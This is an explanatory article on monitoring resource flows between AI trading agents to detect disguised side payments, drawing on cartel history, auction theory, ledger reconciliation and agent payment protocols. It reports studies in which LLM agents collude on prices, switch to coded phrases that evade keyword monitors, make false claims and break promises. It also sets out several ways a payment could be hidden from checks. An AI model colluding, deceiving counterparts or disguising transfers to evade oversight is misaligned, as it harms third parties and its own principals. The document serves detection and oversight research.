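# Monitoring resource flows between AI agents to detect disguised side payments

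## What a disguised side payment between AI agents is

A side payment is value that one party passes to another, outside the approved terms of their dealings, to buy or reward a favor. Examples include payments between members of a price-fixing cartel and a supplier's kickback to a customer's purchasing manager. AI agents that trade with each other could also make side payments. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts for someone else. It can look for suppliers, negotiate, close deals and spend money, often with nobody checking each step. A side payment between two agents is disguised when it is made to look like a transaction with another purpose, or is hidden within one.

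An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The other side of a trade cannot always tell who that is. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, has discussed credentials that an agent could use to prove whom it represents and how far its authority goes. That authority matters because whether a payment is improper depends on what someone has approved.

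A favor is an act that benefits another agent at the expense of the acting agent's own principal or in violation of the system's rules. For example, a purchasing agent might knowingly accept a bad price from a seller at its principal's expense, or a bidder might agree with a rival to stay out of an auction at the auctioneer's expense.

The second case is also collusion, which Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* defines in the usual way as coordination among competitors that benefits them and harms third parties. Ghaemi adds that antitrust law is designed for explicit agreements between people, whereas agents may end up colluding without one just by optimizing for profit. Collusion and side payments overlap, but either can occur without the other. A kickback passes between a buyer and a seller who do not compete, and competitors can keep prices high together without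 transferring anything to each other.

The monitor is the person, program or institution that examines transfers between agents for side payments. The ledger is the record of transfers that the monitor can see, so what it covers depends on who the monitor is. A marketplace operator sees every trade on its marketplace but nothing outside it. A principal may see only its own agent's dealings.

### Two suppliers and a tender

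Suppose two agents, A and B, act for rival suppliers that could bid on a customer's contract. A does not bid, and in return B owes it $3,000. Not bidding costs A $2,000 in expected profit (the profit on the contract multiplied by A's chance of winning it) and is worth $10,000 to B, which can now bid high. B disguises the payment by buying 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one of the processors that AI models run on) from A at $5 each, when the going price in this invented market is $2.

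The invoice comes to $5,000. Computing time at the going price accounts for $2,000 of that, and the remainder is the payment:

hidden transfer = (price paid − arm's-length price) × quantity = ($5 − $2) × 1,000 = $3,000

The arm's-length price is the price that unrelated parties would have agreed on for the same thing in the same circumstances. A monitor doesn't observe this price directly, so it uses an estimate, called the benchmark price. The estimate is usually a range, so the single figure of $3,000 would in practice be a range too.

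A ends up $1,000 ahead and B $7,000 ahead, while the customer who ran the tender gets a worse deal than competition would have produced. Whether anyone else has a grievance depends on where the $3,000 goes. If it goes to A's principal, that principal has gained $1,000 and may be content, even though the deal broke the tender's rules. If A can instead spend the money on tasks its principal never set, the principal has given up $2,000 of expected profit and received nothing. B's principal may notice only that its agent won a lucrative contract, and not that it paid two and a half times the market rate for computing.

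The same $3,000 could reach A in other forms:

- B gives A a dataset that would cost $3,000 to license, and the ledger records a delivery with no price beside it.
- B holds back in a later tender, which raises A's expected profit there by $3,000 and leaves no transfer to record.
- B's principal pays A's principal an extra $3,000 under a contract in some other line of business, in accounts that the monitor does not see.
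- B overpays a third agent, which overpays a fourth, which overpays A, so that the value arrives although A and B never trade with each other.

A price check has a fair chance of detecting the GPU sale. There is no payment to check in the later tender, because B repays A by not acting.

### How far AI agents already trade

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents traded people's real belongings in an office marketplace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then a Claude agent represented each of them on the company's messaging platform. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals, all in ordinary language and without human approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over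 $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard.

That was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic notes that the participants were self-selected. The nearest equivalent in corporate finance has so far moved no money. Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes a trial, announced in November 2026 by JPMorgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card, in which agents carried out simulated currency trades. Hyundai Card's agent monitored the balances of two hypothetical subsidiaries. When one ran short, the agent compared quotes from several banks and instructed an agent on Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain platform, to convert and transfer the funds. The Kinexys agent first verified the requester's identity and authority. It automatically executed requests within set limits, and requests beyond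 those limits were refused or sent to a human.

iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* supplies the figures. The trigger was a Frankfurt balance below €4.5 million, the London subsidiary's pounds paid for the top-up, and the agent could buy up to €800,000. Of the three banks that quoted, two were simulated. Kinexys had also built the agents for both companies, so the trial says little about how agents from rival developers would treat each other. The partners plan to take up that kind of question in the first half of 2027, when they want several agents to negotiate, reach agreements and pay one another directly. JPMorgan has given no date for a commercial service.

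The trial's controls check that an agent is who it claims to be and that it stays within its limits. B's purchase of GPU-hours could pass both checks, because B is a genuine agent and $5,000 may be well within its budget. Hyundai Card's agent also had to compare quotes, which is closer to a test of price, but the paying agent carries out that test itself.

AI agents move real money in narrower settings. In October 2026, Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, started a pilot in which an AI agent pays invoices that a business has already approved. The pilot is already processing transactions between buyers and suppliers, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*. The following month, an agent registered with Visa completed a live purchase of office supplies, according to The Paypers' *Lianlian and Visa complete agentic B2B payment*. In both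 cases, the agent has little room to negotiate its own deal because a business has fixed in advance what the agent may pay for or how much it may spend.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, lets agents buy from and sell to each other in very large numbers of very small payments, some of them fractions of a cent. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, told Fortune (2026) that he did not expect the business to drive much revenue in the next year, though he thought it could become a meaningful market within five years. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, found Visa similarly hopeful in late October about payments between businesses, though AI-driven commerce as a whole remained low. Banks disagree about whether to allow agents to make purchases. JPMorgan blocks agents that try to shop with its customers' credit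 card numbers (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*), while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

None of these accounts describes a side payment. A and B are hypothetical for now, and companies are still building the kind of market they would trade in. This is also the easiest stage at which to decide what the ledger should record.

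### Discounts, gifts and approved transfers

Many legitimate dealings look like B's purchase. A side payment differs from them because it is tied to a favor and nobody entitled to approve it has done so, neither of which can be seen from the price.

An odd price can result from unequal bargaining skill instead of a side payment. Anthropic ran its marketplace in four parallel versions, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly assigned participants either a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. On average, the difference was smaller, with an Opus seller getting $2.68 more for the same item in a market where the median price was $12. Opus agents sold to Haiku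 agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. A monitor who looked only at prices would see value flowing steadily from principals with weaker agents to those with stronger ones, though the cause was better bargaining and not a favor.

A price gap is stronger evidence of a disguised side payment when the good has a standard price. A ten-year-old bicycle with a faulty latch has no going price, so a gap of 70 percent is weak evidence. Computing time is far more standard, so a buyer who pays 150 percent over the market rate looks more suspicious. Even then, the buyer may be incompetent, in a hurry, or paying for a service guarantee that the ledger leaves out.

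A monitor also can't count on the losing principal to complain. Participants in Anthropic's study rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one of the two mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

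An agent can make a side payment by giving a discount as well as by overpaying for a purchase. If A sells computing time at a discounted $1.50 an hour to anyone who orders 10,000 hours, the discount depends on the size of the order, and A's principal has presumably agreed to the policy. If A offered the same price only to B, because B stayed out of a tender, the discount would be a side payment.

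Gifts are harder to judge from the record because nothing comes back. In Anthropic's market, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted on its principal's behalf. A ledger would show this as a transfer at a price of zero, like B's free dataset. But the dog's owner expected no favor in return, and she had a say in the matter, since the two people and the dog met afterward. An agent that spends its principal's money on itself is also ordinarily a warning sign, but one participant had told her agent that it could buy something for itself for under $5, and it offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls.

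The JPMorgan trial contains the clearest case of an authorized transfer. The London subsidiary sends large amounts of money to the Frankfurt subsidiary and gets nothing in exchange. Someone who saw only the flow might well flag it, but the mandate shows that the group set up the transfer on purpose.

But approval has to come from the right party. Even if A's and B's principals both consented to the arrangement over the tender, it would still be improper, because the customer's rules forbid it and the customer bears the cost. A could have earned the same $3,000 properly if B had won the contract and then openly subcontracted part of the work to A, under rules that allowed this.

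### Why watch resources as well as messages

Reading the messages that agents send each other is not a reliable way to detect side payments. An offer to stand aside for $3,000 would be easy to spot in a plain-language transcript, but agents can easily put such an offer in code. Ghaemi's survey describes agents that began using coded phrases after researchers penalized them for colluding openly. Keyword filters missed the code, and it was discovered only by comparing the messages with the prices that followed. Sometimes there may be no transcript to read. A summary carried by PYMNTS contrasts sellers' pricing algorithms, whose public prices an agency can audit, with agents that bargain privately over, say, the last seat on a flight, in exchanges that nobody records and that a human might not be able to read.

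A and B can use any phrase to stand for a promise, but the promise is worth $3,000 to A only if B eventually delivers money, computing time, data or business. A monitor who knows the fair value of what they exchanged can notice that delivery without understanding their conversation.

This approach misses collusion that needs no payment. Ghaemi reports experiments in which agents held prices 15 to 25 percent above the competitive level without communicating, most stably when there were only two of them. Each agent gained directly from the high price, so none owed another anything, and a ledger of transfers between them would have been blank. Payments become useful when some agents gain more from colluding than others, and Ghaemi's taxonomy lists them, along with quotas, under markets with unequal competitors. A and B are in that position. A gives up $2,000 and gets nothing from the contract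 itself, so it has no reason to stand aside unless B covers the loss.

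## Why colluding parties pay each other, and what monitoring can change

Most colluders face the same problem as A and B. An arrangement can raise the colluders' total profit but leave one of them worse off than under competition, and that party will refuse to join unless the others make up the loss.

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of cartel at an auction. Members of a "weak" cartel cannot pay each other, so the best they can do is all submit the same bid and let the auctioneer pick a winner, usually by lot. Members of a "strong" cartel can pay each other and shut out newcomers. They in effect auction the item again among themselves, and the losers can receive a share of the gain.

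Suppose a seller will accept $1,000 or more for a painting that is worth $10,000 to one dealer and $4,000 to another, and each dealer knows the other's figure. If they compete, the price stops at about $4,000, so the first dealer gains $6,000 and the second gains nothing. If both bid $1,000 and the auctioneer tosses a coin, the first dealer's expected gain falls to $4,500 (half of $9,000), so that dealer would rather compete. If the dealers can pay each other, the first can buy the painting unopposed for $1,000, pay the second $2,000 and still gain $7,000. Both dealers then gain more than they would by competing, and the seller receives $3,000 less.

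A monitor who blocked that payment would restore competition. But suppose the painting were worth $9,000 to the second dealer. The first dealer would then gain only $1,000 by competing, while the coin toss would give the first dealer an expected gain of $4,500 and the second $4,000. They would collude without paying each other. Blocking payments protects the seller only when the gains are so unequal that one colluder needs compensation.

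### The cost of passing value in disguise

A disguised payment usually loses some value. If the payment costs B t, A gains only kt, where k is between 0 and 1. Suppose B pays A $5,000 for 1,000 GPU-hours that any other customer would have bought for $2,000. B has no use for them and can resell them for only half the market rate, so it recovers $1,000 and the favor costs it $4,000. A gains $3,000, so k is 0.75. Intermediaries' fees also lower k, as does paying in goods that the recipient values less than cash. A monitor lowers k by blocking the routes that lose the least value, leaving the parties with more wasteful ones.

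The deal survives as long as some payment suits both sides. A needs at least $2,000 to cover its lost profit, so kt must be at least 2,000. B will pay no more than the $10,000 it gains. Both conditions can hold only if

10,000k ≥ 2,000, that is, k ≥ 0.2

Friction alone would therefore have to destroy more than 80% of the payment's value before the deal collapsed. The original payment of $3,000 would stop being enough once k fell below two-thirds, but B could pay more. Making disguise awkward stops deals with thin margins, and the margin here is wide. This estimate assumes a single tender in which A and B know each other's gains, trust each other to perform, and don't fear penalties. It also assumes that B would give up nearly its whole gain if it had to.

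Economists developed this reasoning to study corruption inside organizations. In 1986, Jean Tirole modeled an owner who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet, and the owner can prevent this by offering the supervisor at least as much for an honest report. Later models added the discount k, which lets the owner offer a smaller reward because the bribe loses value in the transfer. In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied colluders who do not know each other's costs. Each has a reason to misstate its costs to get better terms from the others, so a side deal can be hard to strike even without monitoring.

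The customer who runs the tender could use Tirole's remedy and reward A for reporting B's offer. A would then compete as usual and expect its $2,000 profit plus the reward, whereas it could receive at most $10,000 × k from B for standing aside. The reward therefore has to exceed $10,000 × k − $2,000, which is $8,000 if k is 1 and $3,000 if k is 0.5. This works only if A can prove that B made the offer and the reward goes to whoever decides what A does.

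Competition authorities offer leniency instead of cash. Griffin (2000), then a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, described a program in which the first cartel member to confess avoids criminal prosecution. After the department made the terms more generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A and B together gain $8,000 from their deal (B's $10,000 less A's $2,000). If a monitor catches one such deal in twenty, the expected penalty is 5% of the fine, which outweighs the gain only if the fine exceeds $160,000 ($8,000 ÷ 0.05).

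That figure assumes that the payment loses no value, that the pair keeps its gain even when caught, and that it cares only about average results. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although a larger payment may be easier to spot. If the authorities also confiscate the gain from those they catch, the fine needed falls only slightly, to $152,000. Fining A alone doesn't reduce the fine needed. At a price of $3,000, A gains just $1,000, so a fine above $20,000 would deter it, but B gains $7,000 and could use some of that to raise its offer.

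Friction and penalties reinforce each other. The table covers the case where B pays A the least A will accept and B also pays any fine.

| Share of the payment that reaches A (k) | Least that B must pay | Gain left for B | Fine needed at a 5% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $2,000 | $8,000 | over $160,000 |
| 0.75 | $2,667 | $7,333 | over $146,667 |
| 0.50 | $4,000 | $6,000 | over $120,000 |
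| 0.25 | $8,000 | $2,000 | over $40,000 |

A fine of $160,000 is 16 times what A's absence is worth to B. A marketplace may have no power to impose it, and a small supplier may be unable to pay. Better detection reduces the fine needed. If the monitor catches one deal in four, $32,000 is enough. An AI agent ordinarily has no money of its own, so a fine works only if its principal pays and then restrains or replaces the agent.

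### How cartels hid compensation in ordinary sales

*Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* (Leslie, 2018) describes an early twentieth-century bromine cartel whose members paid each other directly when sales departed from the agreed shares. Between the world wars, when cartels were legal in Europe, those in aluminum, steel and cement fined members that sold too much and gave the money to those that had sold too little. Where price-fixing is illegal, paying a rival for nothing in return leaves records that are strong evidence of collusion, so members of modern cartels have mostly compensated each other by buying each other's goods.

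A sale can also reward a rival for staying out of a market, as B rewards A. In the 1920s, Dow Chemical wanted to keep the aluminum producer Alcoa from entering the magnesium business. According to Leslie, Dow sold Alcoa magnesium at 55 cents a pound, 20 cents below the market price, and in exchange Alcoa stayed out. The discount was a hidden payment to Alcoa on every pound.

*How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) describes how cartel members compensated each other in practice, drawing on about 20 cases, mostly from European Commission decisions. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, each producer had a sales quota, and any producer that exceeded its quota had to buy from those that had fallen short. In November 1991, the German company Haarmann & Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agribusiness. It resisted, but eventually complied after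 a senior executive of another member, Hoffmann-La Roche, insisted that the cartel could not hold together otherwise. A Haarmann & Reimer executive said that such compensation never exceeded 2% of the company's worldwide sales, so a monitor looking only for large flows might have missed it.

ADM used the same scheme in the cartel for lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. Each producer reported its monthly sales to one member, which circulated a scoresheet comparing them with the agreed volumes. Griffin explained that at the end of the year, any producer that had sold more than its agreed volume had to buy the excess from producers that had sold less than theirs. This left members little to gain from secretly cutting prices to win extra sales.

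Colluding firms can make compensation of this kind at the going price. In March 1994, the FBI secretly filmed the lysine producers as they fixed the US price at $1.16 a pound. *Lysine* (Connor, 1998) gives ADM's reported production cost as 65 to 70 cents a pound. A producer with those costs that bought lysine from a rival at $1.16 instead of making its own would give up 46 to 51 cents a pound, or more than $1,000 a metric ton. But a monitor who used the going price as the benchmark would calculate a hidden transfer of zero, because the cartel had set that price.

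Even a benchmark free of collusion would show only part of the seller's gain. Connor estimates that the conspiracy raised US prices 12 to 28 percent above the competitive level. The rest of the gain would be ordinary profit on an order the seller would not otherwise have received.

The cartels often did not need compensating purchases. When ADM's lysine sales fell behind, the other producers slowed theirs so that ADM could catch up, and in January 1995 the members found that sales had almost exactly matched the plan. Harrington also reports that the zinc phosphate cartel assigned a large customer for six months to a producer that had undersold, and that the sodium gluconate cartel cut the next year's quota of any member that had oversold. A ledger of transfers between the producers would contain no record of these adjustments.

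Harrington also warns that his evidence comes only from cartels that authorities discovered and successfully prosecuted, which may have been the less effective ones. Cartels that hid their compensation better may be missing from the sample.

### How courts treat sales between competitors

Plaintiffs in American price-fixing cases rarely have direct proof of an agreement. They show that the defendants' prices moved together and present "plus factors", facts that make an agreement a more likely explanation than independent decisions. Leslie argues that sales between competitors should count as a plus factor. Two federal appeals courts have treated these sales very differently.

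The favorable ruling for plaintiffs came in 2002, in a case about high fructose corn syrup. The defendants had bought syrup from each other even when they had spare capacity and could have made it for less. Judge Richard Posner wrote that when a seller meets a surge in demand by buying from a rival instead of expanding its own production, it protects the rival's market share and so prevents conflict within a cartel. But he saw nothing suspicious in a company occasionally buying from a competitor to serve a customer it could not supply at that moment. The case went back to the trial court, and the defendants later settled for hundreds of millions of dollars.

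In *Valspar v. DuPont* (2017), another appeals court ruled for DuPont without a trial. The makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, had announced 31 parallel price increases and sold to each other, sometimes below the market price. Two of the three judges accepted innocent explanations for the sales. The volumes were too small to shift market shares much, Hurricane Katrina had shut down one of DuPont's plants, and some sales fell under a patent agreement made to avoid litigation. The dissenting judge pointed out that one rival, Kronos, had paid DuPont 16% less on average than DuPont's own customers did.

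Leslie's reply on volume is persuasive because cartels use these sales for small corrections, as the 2% figure for citric acid shows. He also notes that the hurricane explains why DuPont wanted to buy, but not why its rivals would sell to it cheaply when they could have tried to win its customers. A monitor has to ask why each side agreed to a trade, because a good explanation for one may not explain the other.

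Leslie is less convincing when he calls such sales inherently suspicious. His examples come almost entirely from known or alleged cartels, and he does not count how often honest competitors trade with each other. Without that number, nobody can say how much suspicion a sale between rivals should raise. He accepts that companies may have good reasons for these trades, such as saving on transport by buying from a plant closer to the customer, and he advises them to write down the reason at the time. He considers a trade more suspicious if the buyer already has stock or spare capacity, the rivals share sales figures, market shares hardly change, or the price differs from the market price.

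### A ring that kept written accounts

Conspirators who owe each other money need some record of the debts. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses the accounts of 11 stamp dealers who colluded at auctions, mostly in New York, for at least 15 years, until 1997. Before each auction, the dealers sent sealed bids to a taxi and limousine driver they employed as their agent. The highest bidder for each lot won the right to it, and the agent or someone else then bid for the group in the real auction, up to the amount of that bid.

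In June 1997, four dealers in the ring wanted the same lot at Sotheby's and bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 among themselves. The ring then bought the lot for $6,750. The dealer who had bid $5,100 received nothing because the lot had sold for more than that. The winner kept half of the $750 gap between $6,750 and $7,500, and the two middle bidders split the other half, receiving $187.50 each. The winner also kept half of the $500 gap between $7,500 and $8,000 and paid the other $250 to the dealer who had bid $8,000. In total, the winner paid out $625, with $437.50 going to the dealer who had bid $8,000 and $187.50 to the dealer who had bid $7,500.

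The dealers added up these sums and settled every quarter. A monitor who saw only the settlements would have struggled to match them to particular lots, since one payment could cover many auctions. The auction houses could see the bids but not the payments. One house learned of a ring and told the dealers it knew, and the ring stopped operating there but continued elsewhere.

The rule for sharing money also made the ring less efficient, much as the theory of collusion under private information would suggest. Because a higher bid within the ring could bring a larger payment, dealers had a reason to bid more than they thought the stamps were worth. As a result, the ring sometimes overpaid, and outside bidders lost stamps or paid inflated prices. Asker estimates that outsiders suffered about as much harm as the sellers. One weak member said he had joined for the payments and not for cheap stamps,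 and the ring had earlier expelled someone it suspected of the same motive.

A dealer outside the stamp ring reported it to the authorities, and the FBI had an informant inside ADM, a member of the lysine cartel, from November 1992. Monitoring payments exposed neither scheme. The stamp dealers' accounts became useful afterward, and came largely from the files of one member who was notorious in the ring for worrying about not getting his share.

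### Collusion that needs no payment

Some colluders rely on threats instead of compensation. Harrington describes a cartel in copper plumbing tubes that had no compensation scheme. Members who broke the rules could expect aggressive competition from the others. In the carbonless paper cartel, the largest producer threatened to push prices down if the others did not follow its increases. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so a monitor sees neither a transfer nor a price war.

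Several cartels divided territory by giving each producer preference in its home country. Others may take turns, repaying one favor with a later one. Companies can also keep prices high without any agreement, by learning how their rivals respond. Connor argues that this takes years of watching each other, and that the lysine producers formed a cartel partly because they did not have that time after ADM's sudden entry in 1991. AI agents may need less time, since in experiments covered by Ghaemi's survey they kept prices high without exchanging messages.

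If A and B had similar costs and an equal chance at every tender, they could collude like McAfee and McMillan's weak cartel, by both quoting the same high price and letting the customer choose between them. The customer would overpay every time, but A and B would have no reason to pay each other, so a monitor could discover the collusion only from the bids.

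## Recording and reconciling every transfer

When colluders do pay each other, a monitor can check the payment only if the ledger describes it in enough detail. B's bank statement lists a payment of $5,000 to A, but nobody can work out that B paid $5 an hour without knowing how many hours of computing time B bought.

### What each entry should contain

A complete entry for B's purchase might look like this, with a few details added to the earlier example:

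| Field | B's purchase | What the monitor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A sells, B buys | How often the two deal with each other |
| Principals and their owners | Two rival suppliers with no common owner | Whether the parties are related |
| Item and quantity | 1,000 GPU-hours on a specified processor | What comparable goods cost |
| Price | $5 an hour, $5,000 in total | The gap from the benchmark price |
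| Payment terms | Full payment within 30 days, no refunds or credits | Hidden loans and rebates |
| Delivery | 1,000 hours, with dates, from the cloud provider's meter | Payment for things that never arrived |
| Stated purpose | Extra capacity for a customer's project | Whether B needed the hours |

Common ownership can explain a transfer, as it did for the two subsidiaries in the JPMorgan trial, or make it more suspicious. If A's principal also owns a third company, C, an overpayment from B to C rewards that principal. A monitor who doesn't know who owns C won't see the connection to A.

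Payment terms matter because credit is worth money. If B pays A $60,000 a year early and borrowing costs 5%, A saves about $3,000 in interest, even though the price looks ordinary. A later refund can also change the buyer's net price. The ledger should therefore keep the original entry and add each correction as a new line.

The stated purpose is only a claim by an agent or its principal, but the monitor can test it. If B said at the time that it needed the hours for a customer's project, the monitor can find out whether the project existed and whether B used the hours it bought. An explanation that B writes after an investigation begins is much weaker evidence. Deliveries without a price, such as B's free dataset, need entries too, even though they are harder to value.

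### Checking that the balances add up

Reconciliation compares the ledger with separate evidence of what each agent holds. For each agent and each resource, over a given period, the figures should satisfy:

opening balance + inflows − outflows − use = closing balance

The monitor gets the opening and closing balances from whoever holds the account, such as a bank for money or a cloud provider for computing time. It adds the inflows in the ledger to the opening balance, subtracts the outflows and the metered use, and compares the result with the closing balance. It then compares the two agents' entries, because anything A sent to B should appear in B's entries as received from A.

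Suppose A and B both hold prepaid computing time with the same provider. Their figures for one month, in GPU-hours, are as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Recorded inflows | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Recorded outflows | 500 | 0 |
| Metered use | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Expected closing balance | 700 | 1,900 |
| Actual closing balance | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Unexplained difference | +400 | −400 |

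On its own, B's shortfall could have many causes, including expired credit or a faulty meter. A's matching surplus makes a transfer more likely, so the monitor asks the provider for its original account records. The records show that B moved 400 hours to A's account mid-month. There is no order, invoice or payment for the transfer, so it was an unrecorded gift.

At the going price of $2, the gift was worth $800. That is less than the $2,000 A needs to make up for staying out of the tender, so if the gift was meant to reward A, it was probably only part of the reward. Reconciliation can't rule out that the principals approved the gift for a good reason and failed to record it.

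The monitor needs a figure for use that doesn't come from B, because B could report 400 hours it gave away as 400 hours of work. A balance shows only the net change over a period, so unrecorded movements in opposite directions can cancel out. This is less likely with daily balances than with monthly ones. The method doesn't work for data, because B still has its dataset after giving A a copy. The monitor instead needs a log of who accessed or received each file.

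Purchases need a further check, which accountants call a three-way match. The order, delivery record and invoice should agree on the item and quantity, the invoice should charge the price in the order, and the payment should equal the invoice total. If B paid for 1,000 hours at the market price of $2 an hour but A delivered only 250, B would have passed A $1,500 that a check of the price alone would miss.

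Some commerce systems for AI agents already keep records that would support this check. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* (2026) specifies an order record that includes the quantities ordered and fulfilled, an append-only log of deliveries, and a separate append-only log of later adjustments such as refunds and credits. Under Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)*, a merchant must mark an order for two items as partly fulfilled if it has delivered only one, and should report any movement of money after the sale as an adjustment.

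B's original purchase would pass all these checks, because the order, delivery, invoice and payment agree. A complete ledger proves that the transfer took place on those terms, but not that $5 was a fair price or that B bought the hours because it needed them.

### What agents claimed about their transfers in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents' statements about what they have sent or will send are a poor substitute for a ledger. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a market simulation run by Andon Labs. The emails came from 20 simulations of one year each, involving 13 models.

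Each simulation usually had four agents running competing vending machine businesses at the same location. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and went out of business after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. The agents set their own prices, bought stock from suppliers, and could see their rivals' prices and stock levels. They could also email each other privately and transfer money or products. They were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

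The researchers called an email misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or otherwise limit competition for customers. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. An AI model classified each email, a program checked its factual claims against the simulator's records, and the model then looked for signs of intent in summaries of the sender's reasoning.

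By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, with at least one in every simulation. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false factual claims and 21% were collusion. When models from two other developers replaced the original judge, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%. All three rates may be too low, because in a sample of 50 emails labeled by one of the researchers, each judge's initial reading caught only 57% of the misaligned ones.

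The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same counterparty, and 1.58 times as high if it was low on stock, though the link with low stock was weaker with the other judges. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, and more capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them. A monitor with limited time could start with pairs of agents that have already misled each other.

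The study also tested whether agents kept their promises to transfer money or products, 525 of which could be checked. Agents kept 56.9% of the 58 promises in misaligned emails but only 31.5% of the 467 in neutral ones. All four models with at least five promises of each kind kept a larger share of those in misaligned emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 83% of its promises in misaligned emails and 29% in neutral ones. The sample of misaligned emails is small, but the 95% confidence interval for their promises (44% to 69%) lies well above the interval for neutral emails (27% to 36%).

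A monitor shouldn't dismiss a promise in a misaligned email, but a kept promise in such an email isn't necessarily a side payment. An email that lied about the sender's inventory and also promised a case of cola at a fair price would count as misaligned, whatever the reason for the sale. Promises in neutral emails were seldom kept, so a ledger that recorded promises as transfers would contain many that never happened.

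Agents also made false claims about past transfers, 137 about payments and 70 about products. They could check payments with a banking tool that listed recent transactions, and in 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. They had no similar tool for products. The inventory tools gave current stock levels but no history of transfers, so a drop of 20 cans could have meant sales to customers or a shipment to a rival. Comparing stock levels before and after would have clearly settled only 4 of the 70 false product claims.

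The missing tool doesn't fully excuse those claims, because the agent had taken part in the supposed transfer and could keep notes. Li and colleagues could not tell poor record-keeping from lying. Their main judge examined the reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims and found no explicit intent to deceive in any of them, but it saw only summaries of that reasoning.

The researchers had better records than the agents, though their paper is inconsistent about how much better. They write in the limitations discussion that they had a ledger of payments but no log of product transfers, which they had to infer from inventory. In an appendix, they list a transfers log among the records their checking program used. If they relied on inventory, they probably missed some false claims about products and may have misjudged some promises. The published promise rates combine money and products, so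 readers can't tell how much any misjudgments affected the rates.

The study did not test whether agents traded at honest prices. The researchers classified emails about stock sales between agents as neutral at any price, unless the emails also involved deception, manipulation, threats or coordination of retail prices. If one agent had rewarded another by buying its cola at double the going rate, the researchers would have classified the email as neutral as long as it described the purchase accurately and politely.

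### What payment protocols record and leave out

Real purchases by AI agents increasingly come with signed records. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to let an agent prove it had permission to buy something. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Mastercard contributed a related framework for a shared record of what users have approved.

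AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records a purchase in two parts. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the agent to buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorizes it to pay for them. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and breaks down the price. The Payment Mandate includes a hash of that signed checkout, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout. This prevents anyone from later passing off the payment as one for different goods. Signed receipts then record whether the checkout and the payment succeeded.

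AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for the payee, the amount and the payment method, among others. A principal can restrict whom its agent pays, how much it pays at a time and how much it spends in total. B's purchase could stay within all these limits, and the records would then be good evidence that B had authority to pay. But the Payment Mandate has no field for common ownership, business purpose or delivery. Delivery belongs in the commerce system's order record.

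AP2 also divides the information among the parties. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, while the payment network and the companies that handle the payment receive the Payment Mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* presents this as a privacy measure that lets each party see only what its role requires. A monitor at the payment network might therefore know that B paid A $5,000 but not what B bought.

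In a dispute, the Checkout Mandate can come from the merchant or from the agent that made the purchase, which here are A and B, the two parties under suspicion. Their signatures make it hard to alter the record unnoticed, but either could fail to keep it or refuse to hand it over. AP2 sets no rules for how long parties must keep records or how an investigator can obtain them. It also lets one company fill several or all of the roles, so records that appear to come from separate parties may have a single source.

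Signatures don't make the contents honest either. In discussing manipulation, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2, notes that the protocol enforces cryptographic correctness without guaranteeing that the information in a mandate is trustworthy. A and B could both sign for computing time at $5 an hour. Because AP2 is for payments, a gift would normally produce no Payment Mandate.

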